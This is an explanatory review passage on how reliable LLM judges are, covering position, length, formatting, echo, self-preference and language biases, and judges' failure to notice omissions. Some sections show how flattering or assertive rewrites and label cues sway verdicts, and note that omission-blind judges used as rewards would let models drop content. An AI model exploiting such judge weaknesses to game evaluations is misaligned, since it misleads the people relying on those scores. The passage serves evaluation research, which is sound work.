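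Without written criteria, two human experts agreed on 65% of pairs when ties were counted and 91% when they were excluded. With a checklist for each request, the figures rose to 92% and 96%, so the checklists mainly helped the experts agree on when to call a tie. The same checklists made little difference to the LLM judges' pairwise verdicts. Li and colleagues tested models from 2025 and earlier, so newer judges may do better.

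Some evidence from user-experience research suggests that judges' agreement with humans is improving. In *Automatic multimodal UX improvement recommendations from LLM agent user simulations* (2026), GPT-5.4 at first judged too generously, and its kappa with the majority of human annotators was only 0.40. Adding one sentence telling it to judge conservatively raised this to 0.48, and the later GPT-5.5 reached 0.59. The mean kappa between two experts was 0.72.

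The paper describes GPT-5.5's result as 82% of the human ceiling, which overstates the judge's performance because a majority is easier to match than a single expert. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) warns against directly comparing judges' agreement with the majority to annotators' agreement with each other. Its judges also matched the majority more often than the annotators matched each other.

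Agreement is much lower for counterspeech, replies that challenge hateful posts. Alali, Ocampo and Ceolin (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech*, tested 12 open-weight models with three prompt styles on four qualities: relevance, coherence, aggressiveness and suitableness. When comparing two replies to the same post, the best of the 144 configurations reached a kappa of 0.245 with expert labels, which a common scale calls "fair" (0.21 to 0.40). Only 63 configurations clearly beat random guessing, and none did so on suitableness, which is whether someone could post the reply without editing it.

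The labeling method probably contributed to these low figures. The experts had scored each reply separately, and Alali and colleagues turned the scores into preferences, with equal scores as ties. About half the pairs became ties, including some in which an expert might have had a preference if asked directly. When the researchers derived a judge's preferences from its own separate scores in the same way, the best kappa rose to 0.353. They also left out closed models and did not let the judges write out their reasoning. The study is good evidence against using these judges for counterspeech, but weaker evidence about stronger judges.

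### Tasks on which people disagree

If people disagree about which answer is better, no judge can match all of them. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (Bamberger, Saenger and colleagues, 2026), 288 people compared arguments for banning single-use plastics. Each person judged 10 pairs from a set of 50 and could not call a tie. Two people judging the same pair agreed 56% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. GPT-5-mini agreed with the majority on 72% of the pairs.

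Despite these two figures, GPT-5-mini may be no better than a typical participant at judging persuasiveness. Each pair had nearly 58 votes, so the majority was much steadier than any individual voter. If two people agree 56% of the time, a single person matches the majority in at most about 67% of pairs. With only 50 pairs, the 95% interval around the judge's 72% runs from about 58% to 83%, which includes 67%. Bamberger and colleagues also checked the judge on only one topic.

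People also often disagree about research ideas. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), human annotators agreed exactly with each other in 44% of cases (interval 30% to 58%), while GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 matched the humans in 64% and 65%. Most of the disagreement was about whether to call a tie, since one side preferred A and the other B in only 10% of the comparisons between people and 7% to 10% of those between people and judges.

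When people agree with each other, an LLM judge can reach high agreement with them, but it doesn't always. In the study by Li and colleagues, web-development experts agreed with each other on about 90% of pairs once they had checklists, but the best judge matched their labels on only 70%.

### Why agreement among judges is not enough

Agreement between judges doesn't show that they agree with humans, so it can't replace human labels, even though those are expensive. Suppose two judges always choose A or B, and disagree on 6% of pairs. On those pairs, exactly one of them matches the human label. On the other 94%, either both match it or neither does. Their average agreement with humans could therefore be anywhere from 3% to 97%.

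On Chatbot Arena, excluding ties, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 agreed with each other 94% of the time, but GPT-4 agreed with human voters only 87% of the time and GPT-3.5 only 83%. If all three figures came from the same votes, both judges would have disagreed with the voter in about 12% of cases. If their disagreements with voters were independent, that figure would be only about 2%. Some of the overlap is noise in the votes, since two good judges will both disagree with a voter who makes an unusual choice, and the rest would be errors that the judges share.

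The gap between models' agreement with each other and their agreement with experts was much larger for counterspeech. When Alali and colleagues asked which of two replies was more coherent, OLMo 2 32B and Llama 3.3 70B had a kappa of 0.764 with each other, but OLMo's kappa with the experts was only 0.214. Across all prompts and qualities, OLMo's average kappa was 0.390 with the other 11 models and 0.107 with the experts. Judging by the models' verdicts alone, the task would have seemed fairly easy.

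Judges also agree with each other more than with humans when they score each response separately. In *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, the average correlation was about 0.83 between two judges and about 0.65 between a judge and a human.

Low agreement with humans can also reflect noisy human scores. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) had three LLM judges assess legal reasoning about cases from the European Court of Human Rights. On comprehensiveness, the judges had an alpha of 0.41 with each other, but each judge's correlation with the average human score was between 0.16 and 0.33. The paper concludes that the judges share a scoring pattern of their own. However, the three human annotators had an alpha of only 0.09. With human scores that noisy, even a perfect judge's correlation with their average would be limited to about 0.5, so the judges may be closer to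 a sound legal assessment than these correlations suggest.

Judges can also agree because they give nearly everything the same verdict. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026) tested judges on the work of AI agents that call software tools. The judges agreed with each other 79.1% of the time when they had a reference answer and 92.6% of the time when they didn't. The paper attributes the higher agreement to verdicts bunching together. Its average kappas, 0.419 with a reference and 0.559 without, imply that the agreement expected by chance rose from about 64% to 83%.

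Shared errors also limit the gain from combining judges. A panel of all six judges in *AgentJudgeBench* only matched the best single judge. *LLMAdBench* (2026) tested eight judges on people's preferences about advertising in chatbot answers. Five of them, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, agreed more with one another than with the other three, so their votes were partly redundant. Pooling judges did worse than using Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model trained on human preferences for this task.

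## What moves a verdict besides the content

Judges can share errors because they respond to the same superficial features of a text, such as its length, layout or confident tone. A team can test whether a feature sways a judge by changing it, keeping the content the same, and counting how often the verdict changes.

### Position

Position bias is a judge's preference for the answer shown first, or second, whatever its content. Its cause isn't well understood, but order seems to matter most when the judge can't tell which answer is better. Norman and colleagues found that swapping the answers changed 10% of verdicts on MT-Bench and 17% on the harder JudgeBench, averaged over 17 judges. The rate was higher on JudgeBench for 13 of the judges, and for GPT-4o-mini it rose from 13% to 38%. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most accurate judges on JudgeBench, changed only about 2% of their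 verdicts there.

Suppose a team compares a new system with an old one on 100 pairs. The team runs the judge on every pair in both orders, and the judge never returns a tie itself.

| New system shown first | New system shown second | Pairs | Recorded as |
|---|---|---|---|
| New wins | New wins | 40 | Win |
| Old wins | Old wins | 28 | Loss |
| New wins | Old wins | 24 | Tie (the judge chose the first answer twice) |
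| Old wins | New wins | 8 | Tie (the judge chose the second answer twice) |

The new system wins 64% of comparisons when its answer comes first and 48% when it comes second, so a team that used only one order could report either a clear lead or a slight deficit. Recording pairs as ties when the verdict changes with the order gives 40 wins, 28 losses and 32 ties, a net win rate of +12%. Counting each tie as half a win gives 56%, the average of 64% and 48%.

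In this example, the judge sees each of 100 pairs in both orders and changes its preferred answer in 32 of them, so the flip rate is 32%. The answer shown first wins 116 of the 200 verdicts, or 58%, so position bias, measured as the distance from an even split, is 0.08. If the judge had favored the first position in 16 of the inconsistent pairs and the second position in the other 16, position bias would be zero, but the flip rate would still be 32%. A team should therefore report both figures.

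Norman and colleagues used this measure on MT-Bench and found position bias ranging from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. Newer models weren't always less biased, since GPT-5.4 scored 0.083 and GPT-4o 0.045. These figures need some caution because the reported bias for nine of the 17 judges is higher than it could be without ties. If a judge never returns a tie, its position bias can't exceed half its flip rate, because only inconsistent pairs contribute to it. Qwen's flip rate was 0.189, so its limit would be about 0.095. Ties could explain the higher values, depending on how the researchers counted them, but the flip rates are easier to interpret.

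*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) found almost no position bias in five judges tested between April and June 2025. Soumik measured bias as the first answer's share of wins minus the second's, which gives a scale from −1 to 1. No judge scored above 0.04. Norman and colleagues also tested one of these judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and their result would be 0.25 on the same scale.

The test pairs probably account for much of the difference. Soumik showed each judge the same answer twice, and a judge that detects the duplicate can call a tie. That doesn't test how it handles two different answers of similar quality. Order clearly still affected these judges' verdicts on 400 real MT-Bench pairs, where recording inconsistent verdicts as ties raised GPT-4o's share of ties from 4% to 21% and Llama 3.3 70B's from 4% to 17%.

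Judging each pair in both orders doubles the number of judge calls. On MT-Bench, where humans called 24% of Soumik's pairs a tie, it raised agreement with humans by 0.7 to 4.7 percentage points. On LLMBar, where every pair has a better answer, it lowered agreement by 1.5 to 11.1 points. Much of this loss comes from the scoring. When the verdict changes with the order, the judge is right in one order and wrong in the other, so using one order at random scores half a point on average, while a tie scores nothing.

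Showing each pair once in a random order removes position bias from the overall win rate without extra calls, though single verdicts can still depend on the order. A team that needs a decision on every pair can instead average the probabilities the judge gives to A, B and a tie over both orders. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) combined the two orders in a similar way. Averaging still takes two calls per pair and requires a model that exposes its probabilities.

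### Length

A longer answer often contains more of what the user asked for, so length is a useful but unreliable clue to quality. Length bias is the part of a judge's preference for longer answers that the content doesn't justify. The two studies appear to differ on length bias even more sharply than on position bias.

Norman and colleagues measured the correlation between the verdict and the difference in length between answers A and B. It was below 0.011 for all 21 judges, and they concluded that length had become much less of a practical concern, at least with their instructions.

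Soumik tested the effect with 50 pairs of answers, one an expanded version of the other, written to add detail but no new facts. The shorter answers averaged 64 words and the expanded ones 178. The bias score is the share of pairs in which the judge preferred the longer answer minus the share in which it preferred the shorter one. The table also gives results for markdown, the symbols that chat programs turn into headings, bold text and lists.

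| Judge | Preference for the longer answer | Preference for markdown over plain prose |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

Three of the five judges preferred longer answers. With 50 pairs the margin of error can be as large as 0.28, so only the results for Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro are clearly different from zero. Some readers may prefer the fuller explanation, and Soumik had no human verdicts on these pairs to check this.

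How verdicts are coded can reverse the result. In Soumik's pairs, the longer answer came first in 34 cases and second in 16. An earlier version of the analysis treated the first answer as the longer one and found that judges preferred concise answers. When Soumik matched each verdict to the longer answer, the result reversed for three judges.

A similar problem could explain the tiny correlations in Norman and colleagues' audit, which used both orders. Their definition doesn't specify which answer counts as A after the swap. Suppose one answer has 300 words, the other has 100, and the judge always picks the longer one. When the long answer comes first, the length difference is +200 and the verdict is A. After the swap, the verdict is B and the difference should be −200. If the analysis keeps the original +200, the two results cancel out and the correlation is zero, even though the judge chose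 by length both times.

The correlations look as if something has cancelled out. With 2,391 comparisons, chance would typically move the correlation about 0.02 from zero even if verdicts had nothing to do with length, but the correlations for 18 of the 21 judges are within 0.005 of zero. A fair judge should also show some correlation, because longer answers are often more complete. The audit is therefore weak evidence that length bias has disappeared, though this doesn't prove a coding error. Soumik's test isolates length better, but it is small and its judges are older.

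Telling the judge to ignore length is easy but doesn't work reliably. Tripathi and colleagues gave their judges this instruction, and the smaller ones still often preferred the wordier answer when both followed the formatting requirements equally well. Asking for step-by-step reasoning can increase the bias toward longer answers. In Soumik's test, it raised GPT-4o's bias from −0.04 to +0.26.

A length-controlled win rate corrects for length after the judging. According to Soumik, Dubois and colleagues introduced the method in 2024. Remeli and Hardt (2026), in *Correct Looks Better*, use a version based on the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each system a strength θ and predicts who wins from the difference in strengths:

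P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θᵢ − θⱼ + w × x)))

Here x is the difference in length between the two answers and w is how strongly length affects the judge. A program fits θ and w to the verdicts, then predicts the win rate with x set to zero. Suppose two systems are equally strong, one writes 150 more words per answer, and each extra 100 words adds 0.5 to the sum in the inner brackets. The wordier system would win 1 / (1 + exp(−0.75)) = 68% of comparisons without the length control and 50% with it.

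Controlling for length takes no extra judge calls, but it needs many comparisons with varied length differences. If one system's answers are always longer by the same amount, the method can't separate the effect of length from the system's strength. It also can't distinguish padding from useful detail, so if a shortened prompt leads to shorter answers because information is missing, the correction may hide a real loss. Because it corrects only the overall win rate, it can't be used to decide whether to accept a particular prompt.

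### Layout and repetition

Markdown had the largest effect in Soumik's tests. Each of the 50 pairs had the same content in markdown and in plain prose, and four of the five judges strongly preferred the markdown. The judges saw each pair in both orders, so position can't explain the result.

Some of this preference for markdown may be reasonable, because headings and lists can make a technical answer easier to follow. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored +1.00 on mathematics, meaning it chose markdown every time, but +0.25 on creative writing. GPT-4o preferred plain prose for creative writing (−0.45). To see if people share the preference, Soumik and a volunteer compared 30 of the pairs. They chose markdown 57% of the time, while the four judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time. Two annotators, one of them the study's author, are too few to establish what readers want, but the judges' highest rates are hard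 to explain as ordinary taste.

The simplest remedy is to remove formatting from both answers before judging. This adds almost no work, but it is wrong for tasks where layout matters, such as writing a table. Asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced the markdown score from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude Sonnet 4, but it also made outputs longer and increased length bias for some judges.

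Text after the answer can also affect the verdict. Some models keep writing after they have finished, repeating their last sentence or the whole question and answer, which Remeli and Hardt call echo. They took 500 pairs of answers to BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, and appended the question and answer three times to one answer in each pair. They then had OpenAI's o3 judge the pairs.

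When both answers were correct or both were wrong, the repetition had a large effect. The judge chose the first answer 65% of the time when neither answer was changed, 29% when the repetition was added to the first answer, and 81% when it was added to the second. The difference between the last two figures is 52 points. When only one answer was correct, that difference was 7 points, and its confidence interval included zero.

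Remeli and Hardt asked the judge which answer was more likely to be correct, and repetition didn't affect correctness, though a user may reasonably dislike it. The judge's preference for answers without repetition can even help when ranking models, because models that repeated themselves also tended to be less accurate. It doesn't help when the task is to decide whether two correct answers are equivalent. Trimming everything after the final answer removes the effect, provided a program can reliably find where the answer ends.

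These effects don't necessarily spoil a ranking of models. Remeli and Hardt ranked between 10 and 27 models on each of five benchmarks with known answers. In about 58% of their comparisons, both answers were correct or both were wrong, so correctness couldn't decide the verdict. On four of the benchmarks, the judge still put more than 90% of model pairs in the same order as accuracy did. Correcting for length, formatting and the judge's preference for its own model family barely changed the rankings. This suggests that judges can rank models well on tasks with right answers, but it doesn't show that their individual verdicts are reliable or that they can judge open-ended requests.

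### The judge's own text and labels

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour text that it, or a model from the same family, wrote. Researchers disagree about the cause. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes several explanations. The judge may recognise its own writing, or it may favour familiar text, which has low perplexity (a measure of how unexpected the words are to a model). The judge's own answers may also be better. According to Roytburg and colleagues, nearly 90% of apparent self-preference comes from judges' difficulty in assessing quality.

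To separate these explanations, Chae and colleagues removed the models' wording. Ten models each chose 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200, and repeated the task 30 times. The same models then scored all 300 selections from 1 to 7 without knowing which model had made them. Seven models gave their own selections higher average scores. Kimi K2.6 showed the largest gap, 1.09 points, but nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's selections highly.

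The researchers then adjusted for each judge's strictness and the quality of each model's selections, and left out two judges that gave nearly everything the same scores. The remaining self-preference was 0.003 points (confidence interval −0.05 to 0.06). This is good evidence that a raw gap can reflect quality rather than bias. However, the experiment removed the familiar wording that may cause self-preference in ordinary text, and the judges scored selections one at a time instead of comparing them.

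Labels had a clearer effect. Judges scored the same selection about 0.4 points higher on average when it was labeled "your own selection" instead of "another language model". All ten judges gave higher scores under the first label, whether or not it was true.

Labels stating when an answer was written or where it came from can change a judge's verdict. *The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) took 100 pairs of answers to everyday questions and labelled each answer with the year it was supposedly written. GPT-4o chose the first answer 72% of the time when it was labelled 2025 and the other 1950, but 42% when the labels were reversed. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the figures were 58% and 42%. Labelling one answer as an expert's and the other as from an unknown source shifted GPT-4o's choices by 18 percentage points. Neither judge mentioned a label in any of its written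 reasons, so reading them wouldn't have revealed the problem.

Removing names, dates and sources from the judge's prompt has no downside unless they matter to the task. Hiding the author's name doesn't hide familiar wording, so a team should also use a judge from a different model family than the systems it compares. This may mean paying for a second model or accepting a less accurate judge. To test for self-preference, the team can check whether the judge favours its own family's answers more than human annotators do on the same pairs. Without human labels, the team can't tell whether the judge is biased or its family's answers are better.

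### Language

Judges can also prefer answers in one language to equally good answers in another. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness or Fluency?*, tested seven judges on translated exam questions in English and 14 other languages. Each pair had one right answer and one wrong one, and in the main test only one of the two was in English. If a judge is right 80% of the time when the correct answer is in English and 60% when it is in the other language, it favours English by 20 points.

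When the question was in English, most judges favoured the English answer. When the question was in the other language, the judges differed. Aya-Expanse-32B still nearly always favoured English, while M-Prometheus-14B, a specialised multilingual judge, nearly always favoured the other language. Overall, the language of the answers influenced the verdict more than the language of the question.

Familiarity, measured by perplexity, explains only part of the preference for English answers. For M-Prometheus-14B and pairs in English and Chinese, the correlation between the judge's preference and the difference in perplexity was about −0.3 to −0.4. Perplexity therefore accounts for only about 9% to 16% of the variation in preference (the square of the correlation). The judge also favoured English answers over Chinese ones with equal perplexity.

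Translating both answers into one language removes the mismatch, but each translation takes another call and can introduce errors or smooth over bad writing. The judge may also work poorly in the chosen language. When both answers were in the same language, the judges were most accurate in European languages and least accurate in Swahili and Yoruba, where some did little better than chance. The gaps between languages were smaller for mathematics and engineering than for subjects such as psychology and business. A team that works in several languages therefore needs human labels in each one.

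### How comparison amplifies small differences

Pairwise judging can make some of these biases worse, because placing two answers side by side draws attention to whatever differs between them, including tone and style. *The Comparative Trap* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2024) compared pairwise judging with scoring each answer separately, using ordinary MT-Bench pairs and LLMBar's adversarial pairs, in which the worse answer looks better.

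On MT-Bench, pairwise judging agreed with humans more often than separate scoring did. GPT-4o reached 69% agreement when it compared the answers and 52% when it scored them separately. Separate scoring was better on LLMBar, where GPT-3.5 chose correctly in 52% of pairs by scoring and 36% by comparing. The gap was much smaller for GPT-4o, a stronger judge, which chose correctly in 88% of pairs by scoring and 86% by comparing.

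Jeong and colleagues read the explanations behind 100 wrong pairwise verdicts and found that 64 had correctly described what was wrong with the answer the judge then chose. They therefore had the judge analyse each answer separately, then compare the two using both analyses. This raised GPT-3.5's accuracy on LLMBar from 36% to 54%, but GPT-4o's hardly changed, and GPT-4o-mini lost three points on MT-Bench. The method takes three calls per pair instead of one, though a team can reuse the analysis of an answer that appears in several comparisons.

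Tripathi and colleagues measured the effect of tone more directly. They recorded which of two MT-Bench answers a judge preferred, then had a second model rewrite the losing answer to sound more assertive, more elaborate or more flattering, with instructions not to change its facts or correct its errors. The pairwise preference flipped in about 35% of cases. When the judge scored the answers separately, the order of the scores flipped in about 9%. The four judges had between 3 and 72 billion parameters, and the larger ones were no more resistant.

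Some of those flips may be justified, because a capable model rewrote answers that often came from much weaker models, and it may have made them clearer as well as more assertive. Rewriting the answers in a neutral tone would have shown how much of the effect came from the rewriting alone. Tripathi and colleagues' other experiment provides better evidence. They used requests with three formatting rules that a program could check, and made the answer that broke some of the rules more assertive. Pairwise judges then picked the correct answer much less often, especially when the other answer broke only one or two rules. Scoring each answer separately remained about as accurate as before.

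Coarse, separate scores can also help judges recognize ties. When both answers followed every rule and so deserved a tie, the judges gave them the same score in 85% to 93% of cases, but called a tie in only 2% to 7% of direct comparisons. However, coarse scores would also hide small, real differences, and direct comparison has advantages when a team needs to choose the best of several answers.

*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) shows what judges do with pairs that they score almost equally. Two judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, were given 29 questions, each with two good answers. Each judge compared every pair 50 times in random order and scored every answer 50 times. The average score gap was 0.19 points out of 10 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.36 for GPT-4.1-mini. The judges could return a tie, but usually picked a winner.

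On average, 13.6% of the verdicts on a pair differed from the judge's most common verdict on it. This rate was about 3% on 14 questions and about 24% on the other 15. In one case it reached 56%, which is possible because the judge could choose among three verdicts. Rewording the instructions without changing their meaning also changed the most common verdict in five of 20 cases.

The data don't fully support Yagubyan's conclusion that direct comparison amplifies differences that don't exist. Both answers averaged more than 9 out of 10, so the scores had little room to show a difference. The judges also gave consistent verdicts on nearly half the questions, which suggests that they were reacting to something. Those verdicts could reflect a small difference in quality or a bias, and without human labels we can't tell which.

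Repeating the comparison reduces randomness. A single verdict matched the most common of the 50 verdicts 86.6% of the time, and raising this to 95% took 11 runs. Setting the temperature to 0 is cheaper and reduced the average disagreement to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini, though one question still had a disagreement rate of 50%. Yagubyan attributes such cases to small numerical variations in the provider's systems, but a judge that always chose the first answer would produce the same result if the order of the answers was still random.

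A team that also scores each answer separately can find pairs where the judge picks a clear winner but the scores are nearly equal, then send those pairs to a human or report them separately. Scoring takes two more calls per pair, or fewer if the team can reuse the scores.

### When judges depart from their own criteria

A judge may not base its verdict on the detailed criteria meant to keep it focused on content. *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) tested this on Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult chatbot requests. The judge compared two answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, then gave an overall verdict. A regression measured how well the five ratings predicted that verdict. If the judge had followed its ratings consistently, they would explain nearly all the variation in its verdicts.

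| Judge | Variation in the verdict that its own ratings don't explain |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 26% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 45% |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 52% |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | about 60% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 71% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 87% to 91% |

These percentages probably overstate how far the judges strayed from the criteria. The judges were instructed to consider how much each criterion should count for each request, so correctness might rightly count more for a mathematics question than for a poem. The regression used the same weights for all requests, so such adjustments counted as unexplained. Even so, they seem unlikely to account for most of DeepSeek-R1-32B's 87% to 91%.

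The judges also had trouble scoring the criteria separately. For most pairs of criteria the rank correlation was above 0.93, so an answer that did well on style usually did well on correctness too. Good models may be better at everything, but correlations this high suggest that an overall impression influenced all five ratings. If so, adding criteria makes the assessment look more detailed without adding much information.

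Soumik's results also suggest that a list of criteria has limited value on its own. Asking judges to rate five criteria before giving a verdict changed their agreement with humans on MT-Bench by −1.0 to +2.2 points. On LLMBar, it lowered Llama 3.3 70B's agreement from 66.5% to 58.5%. The verdict was a separate field in the judge's output, so it did not have to follow from the ratings.

A team can enforce its criteria by calculating the verdict from the ratings with a fixed rule, for example that the more correct answer wins and style counts only when correctness is equal. This requires no extra calls, but the team has to decide in advance how much each criterion matters, and a simple rule may suit some requests badly. The rule also doesn't help if one overall impression has shaped all the ratings. To reduce that risk, the team can ask the judge about each criterion in a separate call, which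 multiplies the cost by the number of criteria. Feuer and colleagues found that separate calls changed the scores considerably but not the ranking of the models.

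## Whether a judge notices that meaning was lost

A judge can react to length or layout when the content hasn't changed. It can also miss a change in content, which matters when a team needs to know whether a shortened text keeps the original meaning.

### Kinds of damage

Shortening can damage a text in at least five ways.

| Damage | Original | Shortened |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | Plan dinner for six, using only the stove. | Plan dinner for six. |
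| Changed scope of a qualifier | The dwarves are funny, except maybe Thorin. | Except for the dwarves, Thorin is funny. |
| Swapped roles | The doctor called the nurse after the patient fainted. | The nurse called the doctor after the patient fainted. |
| Dropped negation | Do not cancel my subscription. | Cancel my subscription. |
| Hardened uncertainty | My brother might come. | My brother is coming. |

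An omission leaves nothing in the shortened text for a judge to object to. Each of the other four kinds of loss leaves a sentence that misstates the original, which a judge can find by comparing the two texts.

The scope and role examples come from *When Less is More* (2026), a study of text compression models. A compressor turns each 256-token passage into a smaller set of vectors (lists of numbers), and a second model reconstructs the passage from them. The researchers then ask questions about the reconstruction that require exact words from the original, covering seven dimensions of what they call semantic drift. The table gives the share of correct answers on web texts for two compressors from the Qwen3 family, each of which reduced passages to 64 vectors.

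| Dimension | What the question asks for | 4 billion parameters | 32 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main topic | The central subject | 86.5% | 60.5% |
| Entity list | All the items in a list | 89.7% | 66.0% |
| Predicate exactness | The exact verb or relation | 92.9% | 61.7% |
| Relation anchor | The phrase that states a cause, contrast or purpose | 80.7% | 53.5% |
| Coreference | What a word such as "it" or "they" refers to | 82.8% | 54.4% |
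| Role binding | Who did something, or to whom | 87.3% | 65.7% |
| Modifier scope | A qualifier, such as a degree or a restriction | 90.4% | 61.1% |

The larger compressor did worse on every dimension, although its reconstructions shared slightly more word sequences with the originals. The paper concludes that larger compressors keep the gist but lose exact relations. The table supports only the claim about lost relations, because scores for answers about the main topic fell by 26 points, about as much as scores for answers about causes and contrasts. On a second set of texts, the same two compressors scored almost equally, though the largest Llama compressors did worse on both sets.

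These models compress text into vectors, so the finding about size may not apply to a model that writes a shorter prompt, but the problem with similarity scores probably does. BERTScore, a common measure of how close two texts are in meaning, was between 0.995 and 0.998 for all five Qwen compressors at this setting, so it barely reflected the difference in the table. A team can use the seven dimensions as a checklist when writing test cases for a judge.

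### Judges find additions more easily than omissions

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested judges on medical notes of the kind that AI scribes write from recorded consultations. They listed the facts in each transcript and repaired a note until it contained them. They then made 293 copies with one fact removed and 202 with one fact added or altered. The judge read the transcript and a single note.

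The eight judge designs combined three choices: whether the judge checked for missing information as well as unsupported statements, whether it gave a yes/no answer or a score from 0 to 10, and whether it was asked once or eight times. All used the same GPT-family model with reasoning switched off. The table shows how often the judge rated the flawed note below its clean version, with each tie counting as half, so random guessing would score 0.5.

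| Looks for missing information | Answer | Times asked | Fact added or altered | Fact removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes/no | 1 | 0.875 | 0.500 |
| No | Yes/no | 8 | 0.904 | 0.509 |
| No | Score | 1 | 0.911 | 0.549 |
| No | Score | 8 | 0.944 | 0.582 |
| Yes | Yes/no | 1 | 0.792 | 0.539 |
| Yes | Yes/no | 8 | 0.869 | 0.591 |
| Yes | Score | 1 | 0.895 | 0.585 |
| Yes | Score | 8 | 0.939 | 0.634 |

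The first four designs had no instruction to look for missing information, so their low scores on omissions are unsurprising. The other four had that instruction and still scored only 0.54 to 0.63.

Most of the failures were ties. When the judge looked for missing information and gave each note one score, it rated the flawed note lower in 27% of the omission pairs and scored both notes the same in 63%. Counting each tie as half correct gives 0.27 + 0.63 / 2 = 0.585. A judge like this would let most omissions through if used to accept or reject notes, and would rarely penalise a model for leaving things out if its scores were used as a reward.

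In practice, a judge usually has to flag a flawed note without a clean version to compare it with. The best design in the table flagged 8.3% of the notes with an omission and 6.5% of the clean ones. The yes/no designs that looked for missing information flagged about 40% of the flawed notes, but also 32% of the clean ones.

A judge from Google's Gemini family had the same weakness. With two of the designs, it scored 0.55 and 0.68 on omissions and over 0.95 on additions and alterations. With one of those designs, however, it flagged about 20% of notes with omissions and fewer than 4% of clean ones. This judge couldn't run without reasoning, so the improvement may come from the reasoning or from the model.

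The gap also appears outside medicine. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) had models review answer keys, which list every acceptable answer to a question. The researchers had added wrong entries and removed correct ones, and the models detected the additions six to seven times as often as the omissions. After subtracting false alarms, the detection rate was 30 percentage points for additions and 9 for omissions, and the interval for omissions included zero.

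### Whether seeing both texts would help

Fox and colleagues had judges score each note separately, then compared the scores. The experiment therefore does not directly test a pairwise judge, which might spot a sentence that appears in only one of the two notes.

In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) came closer to testing whether a model notices lost meaning. They deleted about 10% of the lines from poems, number sequences and code changes, showed a model the original and edited versions together, and asked it to list the missing lines. They scored the answers by F1, which combines the share of missing lines the model found with the share of its reported lines that were really missing.

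When asked to find deleted lines, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning scored 73% on poems, 96% on numbers and 40% on code changes. Added lines were much easier to find, and the three models tested on them scored about 99% on poems and at least 86% on code changes. Models also did worse when fewer lines were missing, which suggests they would struggle to find one dropped instruction in a long prompt.

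Fu and colleagues suggest that language models miss gaps because attention, the mechanism by which a model relates each word to others, has no word to attend to in a gap. When they marked each gap with the words "missing line", Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average score without reasoning rose from 67% to 83%. This fits their explanation but doesn't prove it, because the markers also reveal the number and location of the gaps, which would help any reader. Adding such markers to a shortened prompt also requires already knowing what it lacks.

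Newer models have largely solved the easier parts of this test. In *Croissant Tasks* (2026), Claude 4 Sonnet scored 98.6% on poems and 100% on numbers. On code changes, it scored 23% or 45%, depending on the version of the test code.

Seeing both texts therefore probably helps a capable judge when the shortened version keeps the original wording. But in that case an ordinary file-comparison program finds every deletion with very little computation. Most shortened prompts also rephrase what they keep, so the judge has to compare meanings rather than wording, which AbsenceBench doesn't test.

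A judge that compares two shortened prompts without seeing the original can't notice when both have dropped the same instruction.

### Whether people do better

People may not share this weakness, but the evidence is mixed. Fox and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients. The physicians caught omissions about as often as objective errors, roughly a quarter to a third of each. They did a different task and didn't have the source document, so the result isn't directly comparable.

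*Critical or Compliant?* (2025) found the opposite when people and models checked written-out reasoning. Omissions were the hardest errors for both.

Even in the more favourable study, physicians missed at least two thirds of the omissions, so human labels can also be wrong about missing content. Giving annotators the original text and a list of its facts should make the labels more reliable.

### Remedies that barely helped

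Fox and colleagues tried five ways to improve their judges. The first three were the choices behind the eight designs: asking about missing information, using a score instead of yes or no, and asking eight times instead of once. Each raised the omission result by about 0.04 to 0.05 on average.

Next they changed the prompt of a judge that had been told omissions were not errors. Deleting that line didn't help. Replacing it with an instruction to report omissions raised the share of flawed notes the judge flagged from 16% to 26% without increasing the false-alarm rate, which was already 12%. The judge still scored only 0.556 on omissions.

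Finally, they used GEPA, a program that repeatedly rewrites a prompt in response to its errors. It improved the best of the eight designs by only 0.004 on consultations it hadn't used in its search. When they applied it to a different judge, that judge did 5.2 points better on the notes used to choose the prompt but 2.3 points worse on new ones.

The wording of the prompt mattered much more in *Critical or Compliant?*. The share of omissions detected in written-out reasoning rose from 31% with a general prompt to 79% with one that described the types of error. Both prompts led to false alarms on 20% of the sound examples. A missing step in an argument may be easier to find than a missing allergy in a medical note, because the argument no longer follows without the step, while the note can still read well.

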